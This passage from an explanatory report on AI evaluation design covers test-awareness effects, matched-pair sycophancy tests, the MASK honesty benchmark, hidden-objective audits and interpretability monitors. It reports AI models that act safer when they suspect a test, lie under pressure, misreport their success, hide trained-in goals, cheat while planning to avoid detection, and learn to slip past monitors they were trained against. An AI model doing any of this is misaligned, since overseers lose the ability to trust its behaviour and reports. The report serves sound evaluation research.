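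In SayDo, three models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their written reasoning showed suspicion of a test. The unsafe rates with and without suspicion were 24% and 39% for DeepSeek, 25% and 38% for Kimi K3, and 57% and 63% for Qwen3.8-27B. But suspicion may not be why DeepSeek's rate was lower, because it was suspicious most often in chat, where it was nearly always safe anyway. It suspected a test in 61% of the chats about an imagined robot and in 29% of the episodes with the simulated arm.

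Even if suspicion made no difference within any setting, the published counts imply that DeepSeek would have been unsafe in about 28% of the suspicious episodes and 37% of the others, because the suspicious episodes were concentrated in settings where it was unsafe less often. That accounts for about 9 points of the 15-point difference. Suspicion might explain the rest, but so might an obvious hazard that made the model both suspect a test and refuse.

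### Evidence that a result carries over

An evaluator can check whether signs of a test change a model's behaviour by adding or removing them while keeping everything else the same. peralice's added line is a simple version of this design. Nayan and colleagues' results show why the design also needs a comparison sentence, such as one saying the situation is real, since almost any reminder might make a model more careful. The evaluator should also include harmless requests to see how much the results vary by chance.

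Telling a model it is being tested may not have the same effect as letting it work this out. Researchers with access to a model's internal states can adjust those instead. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was, so they could check that the method had worked.

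A perfectly matched pair of tests may still look nothing like what users do. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model respond in them. This gives realistic prompts before release, but an agent's actions change what it sees next, and old conversations don't contain the results of a new model's actions.

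After release, developers can compare a test's predictions with what happened. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2%. A test that had predicted roughly that rate for the same agents on similar work, and ranked them in the right order, would deserve some trust. The work has to be similar because harder test tasks could make an agent look worse than it is in use, even if it never recognised the test.

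Records of use cannot rule out very rare harms, for the same reason that a clean red-team result cannot. If none of 8,600 independent sessions contained a catastrophic action, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,900.

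## How to design tests that separate the property from its imitation

People were already relying on the tests when researchers found many of the imitators described so far, including the robot program that never read its instructions and the program that calls every record "unsafe". An evaluator can look for imitators while still designing a test, using a procedure more than a century old.

### Clever Hans

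In 1904, many German scientists believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Hans answered by tapping his hoof. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was secretly giving him the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had worked out by 1907 how the horse Hans got his answers. A horse that can add doesn't need the questioner to know the answer, but one that watches the questioner's face for a sign to stop tapping needs to see the face of someone who does. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst's own expression gave the answer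 away even when he tried to control it.

Sending the trainer away had been a control experiment too, but it ruled out only a cheating trainer. Pfungst had a better idea of what the imitator might be. His method can be written as five steps:

1. State the property, including what a system that has it would do in different circumstances.
2. Describe the most plausible imitator in enough detail that someone could build it.
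3. Find cases in which the two would act differently.
4. Write down what each would do in those cases.
5. Run the test and compare the results with both predictions.

The evaluator has to make the predictions before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen them can usually make them fit either explanation. If the results match neither prediction, at least one of the descriptions is wrong and the evaluator has to revise it. The third step can also fail if nobody can find a case in which the property and its imitation would lead to different behaviour, and then no outward test will separate them.

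### A worked example

Sycophancy tests, for example, are meant to measure whether a model's judgement follows the evidence. In one item, the model correctly tells a user that a museum is closed on Mondays. The user insists that it is open but gives no reason, so the model should keep its answer. In a matching item, the model gives the old hours for another museum that recently changed them. The user pastes in the museum's new notice, so the model should change its answer.

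The two obvious imitators are a stubborn model, which never changes its answer, and a sycophantic model, which always does. A principled model gets most items right but makes some mistakes. The table gives invented pass rates for these three models and for a fourth, which changes its answer whenever the user cites a source.

| Model | User is wrong and insists | User is right and gives evidence | Both | User is wrong and cites an irrelevant source | All three |
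|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principled | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Stubborn | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows any source | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A test with only items like the first would rank the stubborn model above the principled one. Averaging the first two columns is better, since it gives the principled model 90% and the stubborn and sycophantic models 50% each. But 50% looks like a mediocre score rather than a complete lack of the property. Requiring a model to pass both items in a pair gives the stubborn and sycophantic models zero.

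The principled model passes 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) if its mistakes on the two kinds of item are independent. It would pass 90% if it always failed both items of the same pairs and 80% if it never failed both, so assuming independence makes little difference here.

A model that tossed a coin to decide whether to change its answer would pass 25% of pairs. A test of only 20 independent pairs, with a pass mark of 13, can separate these two models, because the principled model would pass it about 98% of the time and the coin-tosser about once in 5,400 attempts.

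If an evaluator stops looking for imitators too soon, a model like the fourth can pass. It scores 100% on the pairs, better than the principled model, because in every pair only the user who is right has a source. The evaluator can fix this by adding a third item in which the user is wrong but pastes in a notice, perhaps from a different museum with a similar name. The model must be able to detect the flaw, since even a model with good judgement would accept a perfect forgery.

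FIGS has separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence, but it tests them in different scenarios rather than in matched pairs. Matched pairs are harder to write, partly because the model must start with a wrong answer in one item and a right answer in the other.

No scoring formula can make up for a kind of item that the test lacks. Kaur makes this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that relabelling or combining results can't add information to them. If every user in a test is wrong, a stubborn model and an ideal one will give identical answers, so no calculation on those answers can tell them apart.

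### Changing one detail

The museum pairs work because only the quality of the user's evidence changes. Evaluators can apply the same idea to abilities, as Martha Lewis and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did with analogies. A 2023 paper reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or nearly matched people on problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" A system that understands the analogy moves the last letter one place along the alphabet, while an imitator might rely on letter sequences familiar from its training text.

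To separate these explanations, Lewis and Mitchell invented new alphabets. In some they shuffled a few letters, and in others they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. They gave the new alphabet with each problem, so someone who understood the task could still solve it. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse.

GPT-3 and its early successors are old now, and current models may do better. The older models may also have understood the analogy but lost track of the unfamiliar alphabet. An evaluator can check this by asking separately which symbol comes next. If a model reliably answers that question but still fails the analogy, losing track of the alphabet doesn't explain the failure.

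Evaluators can also test a model by making changes that should not affect its answer. Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output but know how two outputs should be related. For example, a route planner should usually find the same distance between two towns if someone renames a street. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cites experiments in which models' judgements changed with the order of the options, the length of the text or the addition of a decoy option. An evaluator can detect these failures without knowing which recommendation was best.

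As with the adversarial and confirmatory tests of moral competence, the evaluator needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, and can combine the results in one measure:

separation = P(answer changes | relevant change) − P(answer changes | irrelevant change)

A model scores 0 if it never changes its answer or if it answers at random, and would score 1 if it responded only to relevant details. The score doesn't show whether the model changes to the right answer, so it can't replace accuracy where the right answer is known. It also requires agreement about which details are relevant, which is common in arithmetic but often lacking in ethics.

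Small differences between test results can be noise. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice, with identical settings, on 6,596 phrasings of 902 school mathematics questions. Although each model was set to always choose its most probable next token, 1.2% to 2.3% of the outcomes changed between runs. Estimates based on all the phrasings of a question changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. An evaluator who rewords a prompt should therefore also rerun the original wording as a baseline, much as Huang and Zhang did when they measured pushback.

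### Right answers with the wrong rule

Finding the right detail to change is the hardest part, and the model's own explanations can help. Mitchell's group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on a set of puzzles called ConceptARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When people produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the models' other correct answers, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the concept that the puzzle was meant to test.

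A benchmark that scored only the grids would have counted all those answers as successes. The stated rules do not prove how the models solved the puzzles, since a model may describe its method wrongly, and people did not always state the intended rule either. But each unintended rule describes a way to get the right answers without using the intended one. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. If a model's stated rule depended on which digits were largest, an evaluator could assign different digits to the colours without changing the pattern. The model would then fail if it had relied on the digits, but not if it had only described its method badly.

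### Belief and statement

Tests of honesty need a different design, because accuracy can be mistaken for honesty. A model that answers a quiz question correctly may be honest or may have had no reason to lie, and one that answers incorrectly may be lying or mistaken. Many benchmarks of "truthfulness" cannot distinguish these cases because they compare the model's answer only with the facts.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to compare what a model says with what it believes. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by making it a spokesperson for a company with something to hide. Other prompts ask neutrally about the same fact. If the model says under pressure that a product is safe but says in the neutral setting that it is not, that counts as a lie. If it says the product is safe in both settings, it has not lied, even if the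 product is dangerous. The researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the facts.

Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models of the time often lied under pressure. A developer relying on a truthfulness benchmark could have mistaken a model's greater knowledge for honesty.

The neutral answer is still an output and may not be what the model believes. A model that told the same lie with and without pressure would look honest but misinformed. The researchers asked for the belief more than once, which reduced a separate problem, that some models have no settled view. The pressure must also add a motive to lie without adding evidence, or the model might reasonably change its mind. A model playing a spokesperson is arguably acting rather than lying if the user knows about the role, but that objection is much weaker if the answer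 goes to a customer who doesn't. In either case, the benchmark measures whether the model will say what it appears to think is false when its instructions favour doing so, which a buyer may well want to know.

### Models whose traits are known

A designer can follow all five steps and still be wrong about what an imitator would do. The surest check is to run the test on systems that have the property and systems that lack it. This sometimes takes very little work, since a program that never changes its answer can be written in a few minutes.

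A sample of imitators also gives an estimate of P(pass | no property), but the estimate is imprecise if the sample is small. If none of 10 imitators passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If 95% of systems with the property pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass could then be as low as 0.95/0.26, or about 3.7. With no passes among 100 imitators, the upper limit falls to 3% and the ratio is at least 32. These figures assume that the imitators are independent examples of the kind an evaluator would meet in practice, so 100 near-copies of one program would not support the 3% limit.

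Researchers have to make their own examples of models with hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever reward models were said to rate highly, even when users would not want it. They taught it about a list of invented flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher ratings for including chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws on the list that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal. They also trained it not to reveal this goal.

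Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could tell that the fourth team had missed something. A team that finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether there was anything to find.

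One model and four teams are a small sample, and a goal that researchers install on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The exercise also measures only how often auditors find a goal when there is one. The rate of false alarms matters too, as it does for red-team campaigns. To measure it, researchers would have to mix in ordinary models without telling the auditors which were which.

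### Requiring consistency

The designs so far mostly concern what kind of property a model has, but a buyer may also want to know how reliably it uses an ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

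The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% under a strict rule that required them to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The weakest of 12 representative models in a chart scored 18.6% under the same rule. The best five all scored 100% under a lenient rule that counts successes across several attempts, so they evidently had the abilities but did not always use them, which is again the distinction between competence and performance.

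Some of the drop would occur even if a model's mistakes were unrelated to each other. A model that gets 97% of answers right would then get four in a row right only 0.97^4 of the time, or about 89%. The fall to 85.8% therefore does not show that the leading models depend on the exact wording or picture. To find out whether they do, an evaluator could compare how often a model gets all four variants right with how often it gets the same prompt right four times. If the first rate is no lower than the second, the model makes occasional mistakes regardless of the question's form.

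The prompts were also chosen to be difficult for models: each original had to cause at least one error in four tries by at least one of five models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a buyer who needs a model to process text should not treat the overall score as a measure of its reliability on text.

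A strict consistency rule will catch a model that succeeds by luck, but a model that uses a reliable shortcut can pass it. Variants separate the property from an imitator only if the imitator gets at least one wrong. For example, a program that follows any source would give the same response to four rewordings of a museum question, and would fail only if one of them contained an irrelevant source.

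### Evidence from inside the model

Sometimes nobody can find a case in which a model with the property would behave differently from one that imitates it. For example, one model may refuse a dangerous request because of the harm it could do, and another because it predicts that an examiner is watching. If the second model makes that prediction every time, their outputs will match throughout the test. Evidence about their internal states might still distinguish them.

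Lindsey argues in Anthropic's December 2026 update that this kind of evidence is becoming more necessary. People who monitor models usually read their outputs and written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tests that rely on a model stating its rule or suspicion will miss more as models write down less of their reasoning.

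One way to look inside a model is to translate its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, which should encourage descriptions that capture the information in the activation.

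The method has found things that the models' outputs did not reveal. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompts. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents without the tool and could succeed without access to the training data, which the successful human teams in the 2025 exercise had been able to search.

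But a description can also be an imitation. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, and what a reader wants is a true account of what the model is thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether one guarantees the other. Before the main training, Claude normally writes guesses about what a model might be thinking, and the two copies learn from these. The researchers trained one version on Claude's ordinary guesses and another on guesses that Claude had made false on purpose. They measured reconstruction as follows:

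fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always predicting the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The ordinary version scored 0.70 and the version that started from falsehoods scored 0.68, so the score barely distinguished them. Yet 99.3% of the second version's statements were implausible, such as a wrong account of what the text was about, compared with 92.4% of the ordinary version's.

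A likely reason is that both versions usually named the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed for the reconstruction. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and dated model, and a fifth of the usual training documents. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did better: its statements about themes were plausible 64% of the time and its statements about details 24%, though its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. A reader can therefore put some trust in a theme that recurs across many descriptions, but very little in a single detail.

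*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should check methods for explaining AI systems on systems known to lack the property. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity that appeared to predict the emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several methods for explaining AI systems can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters that have learned nothing. An evaluator who claims to have found an "honesty signal" should therefore look for it in a random network too, because a signal that is just as strong there is no evidence of honesty.

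A stronger check is to change the mechanism thought to produce the behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose a model accepts requests it had refused after an evaluator weakens the signal that represents its suspicion of being tested. That suspicion was probably part of the reason it refused. Méloux and colleagues warn that even these experiments can mislead, so the evaluator also needs a comparison, such as an equally large change to an unrelated signal.

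Nobody can yet read a whole model in this way. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can help with safety within six to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to support some of its monitors on deployed models, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Internal evidence is now most useful for suggesting an imitator that nobody had thought of, which an evaluator can then test by other means.

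### What happens when developers train on the test

A test that separates models with the property from models that imitate it may stop working once developers train on it. Suppose a developer has 100 models, 10 of which have the property. The test passes 80% of those 10 and 5% of the other 90. On average, 8 models with the property and 4.5 without it will pass, so 64% of the models that pass have the property.

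The developer then trains all 100 on similar items. If this raises the pass rates to 95% and 60% without giving any more models the property, about 9.5 models with it and 54 without it will pass, so only 15% of the models that pass will have the property. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 16 to about 1.6, although the average score is far higher.

The training might instead have given many of the 90 models the property, and the higher scores would then reflect a real improvement. But the scores would look the same in both cases, as Anthropic found when it trained Claude on situations like those in its blackmail test. Salaudeen and colleagues compare training that improves only the score to "teaching to the test" in schools.

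A developer can weaken a test without training on it. If an imitator has a 5% chance of passing and the developer tries 20 independently trained versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Reporting only the version that passed would greatly overstate the evidence.

Kelly and colleagues have released only about 20% of their prompts. Keeping the rest secret protects against memorised answers but not against a model that learns the general pattern. A model trained on thousands of museum pairs could learn to detect a pasted notice, and it would then pass the secret pairs as easily as the public ones. Evaluators therefore need to hold back whole kinds of test, not just particular questions. They also need to know which tests the developer trained on or used to choose between versions of the model.

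Evidence from a model's internals can lose its value in the same way. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor detects signs of deception, the model may become less deceptive, or it may come to represent deception in a form the monitor misses. A monitor the developer never used in training provides better evidence, at least until someone uses it to choose which model to release.

When a test has been used in training, the evaluator has to return to the second step of the procedure, because the most plausible imitator is now a model that has learned to pass that test. For each common claim, the table lists an imitator that could produce the same score and the evidence that would help rule it out.

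| Claim | Imitator to rule out | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | One that has memorised the answer | A checked success on a new problem |
| It does the task reliably | One that succeeds only on some tries or wordings | Success on repeated tries and on variants |
| It understands the task | One that uses a shortcut | Success where the shortcut gives a wrong answer |
| Its judgement follows the evidence | One that never changes its answer, or always does | Success on both items in matched pairs |
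| It is honest | One that is accurate when it has no reason to lie | Agreement between its beliefs and its statements under pressure |
| It can get people to act | One whose messages only sound persuasive | A count of what people do, compared with a control group |
| It will behave well in unfamiliar situations | One that has learned the test | Good behaviour in kinds of situation not used in training |
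| It acts for a particular reason | One that behaves the same way for another reason | A predicted change in behaviour when researchers alter the internal signal, with a control |
| An audit would find a hidden goal | An audit that misses such goals, or reports them everywhere | Results on models known to have one and models known not to |
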